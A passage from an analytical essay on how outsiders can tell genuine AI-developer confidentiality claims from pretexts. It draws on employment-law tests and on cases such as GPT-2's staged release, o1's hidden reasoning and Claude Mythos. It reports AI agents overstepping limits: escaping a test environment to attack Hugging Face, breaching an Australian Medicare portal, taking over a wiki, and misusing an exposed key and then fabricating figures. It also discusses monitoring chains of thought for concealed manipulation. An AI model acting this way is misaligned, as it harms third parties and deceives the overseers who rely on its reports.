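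xAI appealed on March 17 and filed its opening brief on May 15. California answered on July 15, calling the required disclosures "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that supports the law, expected a decision later in 2026, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). An appeals court could uphold Bernal's order without deciding whether any of xAI's information is really secret, because the question before it is whether he was right to refuse an early injunction.

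### Innocent reasons why documents disagree

Different people at large companies write the safety reports, marketing and legal forms, and they don't always read one another's work. This seems to have happened with Anthropic's California summary. Johnston considers the summary's "billions of tokens" far too low, since Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024. The phrase isn't strictly false, because 15 trillion is 15,000 billion, but it would badly mislead a reader who took it at face value. Anthropic also referred readers to its system cards for the dates when it collected public data, but Johnston found no such dates in the Claude Opus 4.7 card.

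Johnston ran the summary through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which classified all of it as AI-generated. The file's title still contained the word "DRAFT". If he is right, the mismatches probably come from carelessness. A company trying to hide the size of its dataset would be unlikely to choose a figure that any expert would recognize as wrong. Carelessness isn't pretext, though it is a poor excuse for errors in a document that the law requires.

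Some of Johnston's other findings are harder to explain this way. In 2024, Anthropic hired someone to obtain "all the books in the world" for scanning, but the summary doesn't mention scanned books. It also lists no audio data, although Claude has a voice mode. As Johnston acknowledges, Anthropic may have hired another company to do the scanning, or bought its speech software from one. The omissions would then be accurate. But the scanning became public through a copyright dispute, which gives Anthropic a motive for saying little about it, so the omission of scanned books deserves more suspicion than the wrong token count.

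Sometimes the documents describe different things. OpenAI states in its California summary that it first used its datasets to develop systems in 2021, but it had published GPT-3 in 2020. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI left out the data behind earlier systems because the law covers only systems released since 2022. An outsider who noticed only the two dates might accuse the company of lying.

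The public detail may also be coarser than the withheld one, as with SpacexAI's size bands. Timing can matter too, since a developer may finish its safety report a month before it announces a partnership and have good reason to leave out the partner's name until then. So the outsider should record each document's date, and count a match against the developer only if the information was already public when the developer withheld it, or if the developer kept withholding it after it became public.

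If a developer's product page includes a figure that its system card withholds, the simplest way to find out whether the mismatch is accidental is to ask the developer. Once it knows about the mismatch, it can remove the figure from the page or add it to the card. If it keeps advertising the figure and refusing to report it in the card, poor coordination no longer explains the mismatch. The test is much less useful when the search finds no disclosure elsewhere, because the developer could be withholding either a real trade secret or something embarrassing that it has kept out of all its public documents.

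## Does the claim change between releases or between audiences?

Even when no other document contains the withheld information, an outsider can compare the developer's decisions about what to disclose. A developer with an honest reason for secrecy should treat similar information alike, whichever model it concerns and whoever asks for it. US courts make this kind of comparison in employment cases because an employer that fires someone for an illegal reason rarely admits it.

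### How courts look for pretext

The method comes from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green*, a 1973 Supreme Court case. The aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas had laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist. When he reapplied, the company rejected him, citing his part in a protest that blocked roads to its plant. The Court laid out three steps. First, the worker shows that discrimination is plausible, for instance because he was qualified and the job stayed open after the employer rejected him. The employer then gives a legitimate reason, and finally the worker gets a chance to show that this reason is a pretext. The Court thought it especially relevant whether McDonnell Douglas had kept or rehired white employees who had done something comparably serious.

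In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), the company said it had fired Roger Reeves, a 57-year-old supervisor, over inaccurate attendance records, and he produced evidence that the records were accurate. The Court held that jurors who disbelieve an employer's reason may infer discrimination from its falsity, together with the worker's other evidence. They don't have to, because the real reason might be another one that the law allows. An outsider who disproves a trade secret claim is in the same position, since the developer may have been hiding a scandal or may have had an ordinary reason that it didn't state. Lower courts also count changing explanations and departures from usual procedures against an employer.

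In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court found that the government had given a pretext for deciding to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had said the Justice Department wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal records showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The Court called the stated reason "contrived" and sent the decision back. It also held that judges can't reject an official's stated reason merely because he may have had unstated ones. The judges had emails and testimony, which people judging an AI developer almost never have.

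The table turns each kind of evidence into a question about AI releases.

| Evidence in court | Question for an AI developer | Common innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation changed | Has it given different reasons for withholding the same kind of information? | The market or the technology changed |
| The employer departed from its usual practice | Did it publish this for earlier models? | The new model is a different kind of product |
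| It treated a similar case differently | Did it publish a comparable but more flattering item? | The items differ in a way outsiders can't see |
| The reason came after the decision | Had it decided to withhold before anyone raised this reason? | People often act on a sound reason before writing it down |

An employer defending a lawsuit has to give a reason, but an AI developer can leave information out without giving one, so outsiders have no stated reason to test.

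### One kind of information across several releases

To apply these questions across releases, an outsider picks one narrow category, such as the model's size, and looks for it in each of the developer's system cards in order. For each release, the outsider records whether the developer published the information, withheld it as confidential, withheld it for another stated reason, or left it out without comment. The last three are easy to confuse. A developer that never mentions a subject may be hiding something, but it hasn't made a confidentiality claim that could be a pretext.

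OpenAI's disclosures about its main models, and its reasons for withholding information, have changed between releases. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of parameters, 175 billion, and listed the training datasets with each one's share of the mix. For GPT-4, OpenAI withheld this kind of information, citing competition and safety. The 2025 GPT-5 system card described the model's data sources in a few general sentences and gave neither a parameter count nor a reason for omitting it.

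OpenAI's departure from past practice between GPT-3 and GPT-4 has a good explanation, because the company had far more to lose to rivals by 2023. Its later silence is a little odder. Sutskever had predicted that safety would become a stronger reason for withholding details, so one might have expected OpenAI to cite it more often. The company may simply see no point in repeating a well-known policy. Giving no reason also lets it avoid saying whether the safety half of its 2023 explanation still applies.

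A change in a policy's wording can matter too. When Anthropic dropped the word "directly" from its rule on redacting text that would increase misuse risks, it gave itself room for more redactions, though the change may have been only a stylistic edit. An outsider could check whether Anthropic used that room by looking for topics it discussed openly under the old wording and redacted under the new one.

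### Late and missing system cards

OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Google explained its late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by describing the model's first public version as experimental. xAI also published its card for Grok 4 late, about six weeks after the model's launch in July 2025.

None of the three companies made a confidentiality claim. Google and OpenAI argued that their usual practice didn't cover the release, and xAI doesn't appear to have cited secrecy. An outsider who counted these cases as pretextual secrecy would wrongly accuse the companies of using confidentiality as a false excuse.

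Asking whether similar cases were treated differently is still a useful test of the reasons that Google and OpenAI did give. Two months before GPT-4.1, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4.5, and in the first version it also described that model as not a frontier model. So the label alone doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 had no system card. But GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model at the time, while GPT-4.1 was a smaller one sold to software developers, which may explain the different treatment. Google's reason is weaker because the public was already using the experimental version, and its risks to them didn't depend on what Google called it.

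Missing cards also make it harder to compare releases. If a developer publishes no card for a model, outsiders cannot tell whether a worrying trend began with that model or the next, and the developer can describe almost any later practice as normal.

### Telling a regulator more than the public

Giving a regulator more information than the public is usually consistent with an honest confidentiality claim. Regulators can often keep a document confidential and have the powers and staff to act on it, so disclosure to them has much of the benefit of publication with less of the harm. METR's access to Anthropic's unredacted drafts worked in a similar way.

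The order in which audiences learn something is more revealing. Suppose a developer refuses to give a regulator its safety test results, citing trade secrets, but shows them to investors or large customers under non-disclosure agreements. The regulator's staff may face penalties for leaking, while a customer may also be buying from the developer's rivals. Fear of competitors can't explain why the developer chose the riskier audience. It may instead have feared an investigation, in which case the trade secret claim was a pretext. The developer might still have an honest worry about public-records laws, which can force an agency to release what it receives, so the outsider should find out whether the documents would have been exempt.

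California's lawsuit against OpenAI raises but does not settle this question. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction, broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated and sued in November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to provide detailed information on all the incidents. The complaint contrasts this with the 27 incidents the company disclosed publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

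The gap between 27 and 80 is weak evidence of pretext. The difference is in the direction one would normally expect, and OpenAI may count incidents differently for the two audiences. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the 80 are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

A smaller detail in the complaint is more suspicious. The state says that OpenAI gave it redacted copies of a few dozen "external communications" about security incidents. If these were messages to affected companies, OpenAI had already shown the full text to people outside the company and was now hiding part of it from investigators. OpenAI could have had an honest reason, such as protecting the recipients' names or details of unfixed holes in their systems. Each recipient would also have seen only its own message, whereas the state would have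 had the whole set. The public can't tell whether the redactions were honest without seeing which passages OpenAI removed.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab has. The case shows why a company might hesitate to share information with a regulator that can sue it, since Bonta put the figure of 80 in a public complaint. That fear is reasonable, but it doesn't make the information a trade secret or an information hazard.

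Giving different reasons to different audiences is rarer than changing them between releases, and it is stronger evidence of pretext. A change of emphasis, such as Sutskever's ranking of competition above safety after the GPT-4 report, is weak evidence. A contradiction would be stronger, for example if a developer told a regulator that a test result was a trade secret but told customers that the test was never run.

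With the same illustrative 20% prior, if a developer's reason changes from one year to the next in 30% of pretexts and 15% of genuine claims, such a change raises the probability of pretext to 33%. If two audiences get contradictory reasons for the same decision in 20% of pretexts but only 2% of genuine claims, a contradiction raises it to 71%. The contradiction is stronger evidence because changed circumstances can explain a new reason a year later, but not different reasons in two letters sent the same week. The outsider still needs to rule out that two departments answered without consulting each other.

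### Confidential channels to governments

Some laws now require AI developers to disclose information privately to the government. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ calculations. The Act lets developers submit the summaries confidentially and exempts the summaries from public-records requests.

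A developer can't plausibly justify telling the regulator nothing by arguing that its summary would reach competitors through a records request. The summaries change little for the public, who learn that a developer with an assessment must file one, but not what it contains or whether it matches the company's published risk report. If a developer gave the state a worse picture than it gave the public, only the state's staff could notice. The penalty of up to $1 million for a materially false statement about compliance gives the company some reason to keep its accounts consistent.

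The federal channel is more opaque because the government itself is keeping the details secret. Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, provides for voluntary testing run by the National Security Agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Semafor reported that the White House had discussed a framework for evaluating models' cybersecurity risks with OpenAI and Anthropic but didn't plan to publish the details. The government was asking developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. Critics objected that nobody approves medicines or tests car safety by secret methods. The Semafor columnist replied that there was little to hide yet because the science of testing these models was so immature, and that the government would want to keep secret any findings useful for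 hacking.

The reply justifies keeping the results secret better than it justifies keeping the framework secret. If the government published the list of tests, outsiders would know which results exist and could ask each developer for them. Without the list, a developer can say the government tested its model, but readers can't tell what it tested or what would have counted as failing. A developer can also honestly say it has to keep the results confidential for the government's sake, and nobody outside can check. Developers don't necessarily want this secrecy. Whitford (2026), in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US*, reported in July that technology companies as well as policy groups were worried about their government's lack of transparency.

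### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent hacked into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Somebody had asked it to research medical spending, and it turned to the site after failing to get non-public data from another health agency. It retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the fullest timeline, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

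The public learned of the breach about three months after it happened. That delay had three parts, with a different explanation for each.

| Period in 2026 | Length | Who knew | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | 54 days | Apparently nobody | OpenAI hadn't yet found the breach in its records |
| August 12 to September 10 | 29 days | OpenAI | It wanted more facts before telling those affected |
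| September 10 to 23 | 13 days | OpenAI and a growing number of officials | The agency was investigating and wanted a say in any announcement |

The first two lengths are approximate because OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12 but may have found it somewhat earlier, during a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. OpenAI could not have disclosed the breach before finding it, although its failure to notice the breach at the time is a serious problem in itself.

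The last 13 days look worse for OpenAI than they were. On September 18, Garrett McDonald, the chief information security officer of Services Australia, which runs the portal, wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything "without mutual agreement". Staff in the minister's office were already worried that the company would announce the breach before the government did. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese eventually made it public, as *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported on September 23. An outsider that week might have blamed OpenAI for the silence, even though Services Australia wanted it.

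OpenAI has to answer for the 29 days in the middle. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that "we wanted to understand more of the facts" before speaking to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That is a fair reason for not telling the public, since early accounts of a hack are often wrong, but a poor one for not telling Services Australia, which was running a website with a security hole. The agency took the portal offline the same day it confirmed the problem.

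When asked why OpenAI hadn't gone straight to ministers, Kwon said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This doesn't contradict his other answer, which explained the delay rather than the choice of recipient, so the two answers aren't evidence against OpenAI under the shifting-explanations test.

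OpenAI's response to another incident offers slightly more evidence of selective disclosure. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and that company officials knew but had chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. Readers would assume from this reply that OpenAI disclosed security incidents. But its security team had by then known for weeks about the Medicare breach, which was plainly a security incident, and the public hadn't heard of it.

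It is hard to show that OpenAI departed from its usual disclosure practice, because it had little consistent practice to depart from. On September 16 it conceded that its disclosures of misbehaving agents had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026).

OpenAI's choice of recipient for the breach report can be compared with its handling of an earlier announcement. In August 2025, an OpenAI representative emailed Australia's industry department a "commercially confidential" note that the company would announce an Australian office four days later (DISR, 2026). So OpenAI had a government contact with whom it shared good news in advance, but it reported the breach to a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Security researchers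 do normally report holes to inboxes like this one, and different teams probably wrote the two emails. But unlike a researcher who had only spotted a hole, OpenAI was reporting one that its own agent had gone through.

The remaining test is whether OpenAI treated like cases alike.

| Incident | Did anyone outside already know? | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Yes, the victim | Hugging Face disclosed it, then OpenAI |
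| Agents reaching the internet in outside evaluators' tests | Yes, the evaluators | OpenAI disclosed it |
| German wiki | Yes, Reuters | Reuters reported it, then OpenAI confirmed it |
| Six cases of misbehaving models | Apparently not | OpenAI disclosed them on September 16 |
| Medicare portal | No | OpenAI told the agency, and the prime minister told the public |

OpenAI mostly disclosed incidents that somebody else could have revealed, which is consistent with a company that discloses only when it has to. The six cases are evidence against that explanation, because they were embarrassing and OpenAI volunteered them. In one, a model used an exposed access key without authorization and then made up the figures it couldn't find. But none of the six was a break-in at a government agency, so they aren't closely comparable to the Medicare case.

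The best evidence in OpenAI's favor is the email itself. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light if the company hadn't reported it. The evidence suggests a slow and badly organized response more than a pretext, though reluctance to report bad news may have contributed to the delay. The email went out within days of the Reuters story about the wiki, which may be a coincidence.

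Dave Orr, head of safeguards at Anthropic, a direct competitor, told the same inquiry that his company would notify Australia of such an incident "within a matter of days, or sooner". But he was describing a hypothetical case, and Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI had reported earlier incidents months after the fact, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

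OpenAI's later conduct is a better comparison. By the time of the hearing, it had reported another hack, of a New South Wales government system, within 48 hours. It credited the speed to new monitoring that raises an alarm during training. But public anger over Medicare must also have made a second delay look very damaging, so we can't tell from the faster report whether the August delay was innocent.

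Outsiders can now check OpenAI's disclosures against its own standard. Under the framework it published on September 16, OpenAI is to disclose incidents within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within 12 if they need a minor investigation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Complex cases, particularly those involving third parties, can take longer. The Medicare breach would have been one of these, so the framework sets no firm deadline for the kind of incident where the delay did the most damage.

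## When secrecy is lifted: what the timing says about the original claim

Developers sometimes end their secrecy by publishing a figure they used to withhold, or by opening a model to everyone after limiting it to a few partners. The stated reason for the secrecy suggests when it should end. If a developer withheld information because attackers could use it, it should publish once the information no longer helps them or they can get it elsewhere. If it was trying to stay ahead of rivals, it should publish once they have caught up. Outsiders can compare the expected timing with the actual date.

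### What changed in between

To apply the timing test, an outsider records the developer's exact words, the date of the claim and the date the secrecy ended, then lists what changed between the two dates.

| What may have changed | Where to look | What it suggests if the release followed |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard | New measurements of what an attacker could do | The safety reason was probably real |
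| Safeguards | Filters or fixes that didn't exist before | The same, if they address the harm the developer named |
| Evidence of misuse | Monitoring of versions already in use | The developer was waiting to find out |
| Defenders' readiness | Repaired software, detection tools | The developer was buying time |
| Rivals' releases | An equivalent model, or the same information | Either less harm from releasing or more commercial pressure |
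| Revenue | Lost customers, a new product to sell | Commercial motives mattered |

Finally, the outsider asks which change the release followed, and whether that change relates to the reason the developer gave for secrecy. A condition that already held when the developer made the claim can't explain why the secrecy ended. Several changes often happen at about the same time, and then the dates alone can't show which one led to the release.

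The timing of a release can test a confidentiality claim only if the developer chose the date. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes a 2022 case in which the developer didn't. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but somebody leaked them 12 days later, so the date isn't evidence of the company's motives.

It also matters whether the developer withheld a model or information about one. A developer may share a great deal about a model that people can't use, or let people use a model while keeping some fact about it secret. Strictly, only withholding information involves a confidentiality claim, but the timing test works in both cases.

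| Case | The model | Information about the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Largest version withheld for nine months | Size and test results published, dataset and training code withheld |
| OpenAI's o1, 2024 | Available from launch | Raw reasoning withheld |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Limited to selected organizations | System card of 244 pages published |

The GPT-4 report is similar to the o1 case because OpenAI withheld facts about a model it was selling. Publishing a number or a model's weights is permanent, but a developer can cut off access to a model on its own servers, as Anthropic temporarily did in 2026 with two models it had just launched. An honest developer can therefore lift a restriction on a hosted model with less certainty that the danger has passed than it would need before publishing.

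### GPT-2's staged release

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. The company released only a much smaller version, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It said it worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It also withheld the dataset and training code but published a paper describing the model.

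OpenAI presented the secrecy as a delay from the beginning and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right, which affects how to read what came later. It acknowledged that day that some researchers could already reproduce the model, and said that withholding it would limit who did so at first and give people more time to discuss the implications. It also promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

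The company then released larger versions in stages.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Fear of misuse |
| May | 355 million | Many others could probably train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse |

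Later evidence on the hazard was no more reassuring. In August, OpenAI reported a study by its partners at Cornell in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI said results like this made it more cautious about releasing language models. In November, it added that the Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism had shown extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for four ideologies.

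OpenAI's better argument was that releasing the full model added little. On Cornell's 10-point credibility scale, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version released in August scored 6.72, and the full model scored 6.91. Anyone who wanted to fool readers could already do so almost as well with the August version.

Safeguards hadn't solved the problem either. In August, OpenAI thought a program for detecting machine-written text would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. In November, its best detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI said was too low to rely on alone. It released both the model and the detector anyway, while admitting that attackers could study the detector to evade it.

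The release did follow evidence about misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's account of the process, describes monitoring public forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. The researchers found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but no sign that those people had the skill or plans to do it. They attributed the talk, which had declined by mid-May, to media attention after the February announcement, so publicity about the danger had drawn some interest from would-be abusers. They also warned that governments and other skilled groups were much harder to monitor.

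By August, no one had publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size, though several groups could train one and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. By November, others had released larger models. OpenAI said it was continuing with its original plan anyway, to give people a complete example of a staged release.

Solaiman and colleagues also argued that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, since motivated people could replicate the model whether or not OpenAI released it. A skeptic could point out that OpenAI had known this in February. The argument is therefore a weak explanation of why the secrecy ended, but it fits the original claim well enough, because OpenAI had said only that secrecy would gain time.

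Revenue is a weak explanation for the secrecy, because OpenAI gave the model away. The more plausible charge is that it wanted publicity. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His own institute had released a similar model, Grover, in stages. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would need historical examples of how to handle risky research and had to create them. Clark was acknowledging a second motive, setting a precedent, but OpenAI had already said in February that it meant the decision as an experiment in publication norms.

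Commentators disagreed at the time about whether OpenAI should have released the model at once. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold it, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) argued for release, though its writer didn't claim to know whether OpenAI had been wrong. The timing gives little support to a charge of pretext. OpenAI kept to the six-month review it had promised, and in August it said it expected to release the full model within a few months unless partners' findings or misuse changed its mind.

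### o1's hidden reasoning

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. Before answering, the model works through the problem step by step in a long written *chain of thought*. Users saw only a model-written summary of it. OpenAI explained why in a section of *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) titled "Hiding the Chains of Thought".

OpenAI's most detailed reason for hiding the chain of thought concerned safety. It hoped to monitor the chain for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating its user, which works only if the model writes down what it is really doing. A model trained to make its reasoning look polite and compliant might learn to leave the bad parts out. So OpenAI did not train the reasoning this way, and didn't want to show users whatever it might contain as a result. It listed the factors it had weighed as "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the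 chain of thought monitoring".

OpenAI published full chains of thought for a handful of difficult problems on which it wanted to show off the model. This selective disclosure was presumably favorable to OpenAI, but it was compatible with the competitive reason for secrecy. A rival can imitate a model by training on large numbers of its outputs, a technique called *distillation*, but a few examples are nearly useless for that.

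Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, also read the competitive reason as a wish to stop other models from training on o1's reasoning. He was unhappy with the decision because he builds software on these models and wants to see how they reach their answers. To enforce the secrecy, OpenAI threatened to ban users who tried to trick o1 into revealing its full reasoning, according to Jackson (2025) in *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*.

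Then DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, a competing model that anyone could download and that showed all of its reasoning. On January 31, 2025, Sam Altman and colleagues answered questions on Reddit. Reece (2025) noted that their answers included a plan to show "more thinking like R1". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, wrote that showing everything "leads to competitive distillation" but that people wanted it, so the company would look for a balance. About a week later, OpenAI began showing much fuller summaries for its newer model, o3-mini.

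| Reason in September 2024 | What had changed by February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Keep the reasoning untrained so that OpenAI can monitor it | Nothing, and the raw reasoning stayed hidden |
| Don't show users unaligned reasoning | OpenAI added a step that removes unsafe passages from the summary |
| Competitive advantage | A rival was showing all of its reasoning |
| User experience | Users were asking for more detail |

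The release of R1 best explains the date. TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3's reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) argued that R1 put pressure on OpenAI because it was open, cheap and transparent. In the writer's experiments, o1 was slightly better at handling messy web data, but R1 was more useful overall. When R1 failed, its reasoning showed that the component that fetched the data was at fault, whereas o1 gave only a wrong answer and a vague account of how it got there.

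Once R1 was available, OpenAI lost customers by hiding o1's reasoning. Hiding it may also have protected OpenAI less, since a company that wanted examples of good reasoning to train on could take them from R1, though perhaps not ones as good as o1's.

The timing doesn't reveal a hidden motive, because OpenAI had named competition as a factor in 2024. But it does suggest that safety wasn't the reason the original summaries were so thin. The need for monitoring is a reason to hide the raw text and not train on it, but it isn't a reason to keep the summaries short. Filtering out unsafe passages might have been harder in September than in February, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have said so. As with the GPT-4 report, safety was a real reason to withhold some of the material, and it also helped OpenAI justify withholding the rest.

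In February, days after Weil had given distillation as the reason for hiding the raw reasoning, a spokesperson gave Jackson another, saying it remained hidden "as it's hard to understand". Both can be true, but the difficulty of the text is a reason to offer a summary alongside it, and hardly a reason to ban people who try to see it.

Providers still keep the raw reasoning text secret. They now send it to customers in encrypted form, which the customers' software can't read or alter. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (May 2026), a cryptographer's post, argues that companies usually have a good reason for going to this much trouble, and looks for that reason in OpenAI's 2024 explanation.

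OpenAI does expose the raw reasoning of its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes the access as meant for analysis and safety research, and tells developers not to show the text to ordinary users because it may contain harmful content or reveal the developer's instructions to the model. This is consistent with the 2024 worry about users, but it also suggests that safety doesn't require hiding the text from developers and researchers. The two products differ in that a rival can already copy all of gpt-oss, so hiding its reasoning would protect nothing.

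### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and wrote in its system card that it had decided not to make the model generally available because of the model's "large increase in capabilities." Its main worry was that the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic instead gave access to about 50 organizations through Project Glasswing, a program to fix flaws in important software before attackers found them.

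Anthropic published plenty of information about Mythos Preview, a model it wasn't selling to the public. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that the company had never before published a model card for such a model. Companies usually do the reverse, selling a model while staying guarded about its contents.

In a passage that Willison quoted, Anthropic also said that it eventually wanted users to be able to deploy models of this class safely at scale, but that it first needed better safeguards to "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". It planned to introduce these safeguards with an Opus model that posed less risk. Willison thought the security risks were credible and the extra time for defenders was a reasonable trade-off.

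On June 9, 63 days after the April announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, without safeguards someone could use Fable 5 to do serious damage in areas like cybersecurity, so the company launched it with classifiers that screen out certain topics. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Fable 5 passes blocked questions about hacking and biology to another model, Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 without those classifiers. AWS (2026) said that Mythos 5 would go only to the small group of customers who already had Mythos Preview.

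Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) drew attention to how Anthropic went, in under three months, from judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient to selling a public version.

The release followed several changes at once:

- The hazard had not shrunk, since Anthropic described Fable 5 as more capable than anything it had ever made generally available.
- Anthropic had new safeguards, aimed at the harm it had named in April.
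- Defenders had made progress. A week earlier, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and it added about 150 organizations. Finding a flaw is only the first step to fixing it, however.
- Anthropic could now sell a model of this class to all its customers.

The commercial motive is obvious, but so is the match between the April condition and the June release. Anthropic had named safeguards as the obstacle, and it launched with safeguards. It also kept the restriction where those safeguards were absent, on Mythos 5. A company using danger as an excuse would have had less reason to divide the product along the line of the hazard. (It might still do so to charge more for the restricted version, or to keep up appearances.)

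Anthropic's promise to try the safeguards on an Opus model first gives outsiders something more specific to check. Opus 4.6 was its newest Opus model in April, and Opus 4.8 was available by June, so there was time for a trial. Outsiders applying the test would compare the system cards to see whether those Opus models had the same safeguards that later protected Fable 5, and how often attackers got past them. Without that comparison, they are relying on Anthropic's judgment that nine weeks' work was enough.

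Anthropic loosened access further on October 6, when it announced in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that qualifying security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access, with less blocking at the higher levels. The change fits a defensive purpose, because the people admitted have to show that they do security work, but it also brings in more customers.

The timing test doesn't apply to facts that Anthropic still withholds. *Behold Mythos!* listed the June models' parameter count, architecture, and training data and methods as undisclosed. Anthropic had not tied these to the cyber risk, so the release of the model doesn't show whether Anthropic has good reasons for keeping them secret.

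### Does convenient timing discredit the claim?

People who distrust these claims can argue as follows. A developer announces that a model is too dangerous to release, then releases it a few months later. The dangerous capability is still there, but the developer now has something to gain, such as sales or a response to a rival. Commercial interest therefore probably decided both the secrecy and its end, and danger was at best a secondary reason. The secrecy may also have helped the developer by advertising the model's power, since calling a model too dangerous to release is a striking claim. In its coverage of the Fable 5 launch, Fortune reminded readers that Anthropic "initially deemed the model too dangerous to release" (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

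Most of the disagreement is over whether the danger was the same when secrecy was claimed as when it was lifted. A model's abilities can stay the same while the harm from releasing it falls.

A developer may release a model it had withheld because new safeguards have reduced the risk. If a classifier reliably stops a model from helping with hacking, the public version is less dangerous than the unprotected one, even though the underlying model is identical. This explanation is strong if the developer said beforehand what it was waiting for, the safeguards address the danger it described, and someone outside the company has tested them. If the developer first mentions a safeguard on the day of release, outsiders have much less evidence for judging the explanation.

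A rival's release can also reduce the harm from releasing a model. Suppose 100 groups would misuse a model if they could get it, and a rival publishes an equally capable model that 90 of them can run. Releasing the first model now adds 10 misusers instead of 100. This holds only if the rival's model is about as capable and as easy to get. Some groups had privately replicated GPT-2 by August 2019, but this made little difference to an unskilled spammer, who couldn't use their unpublished models. The larger models released by November might have.

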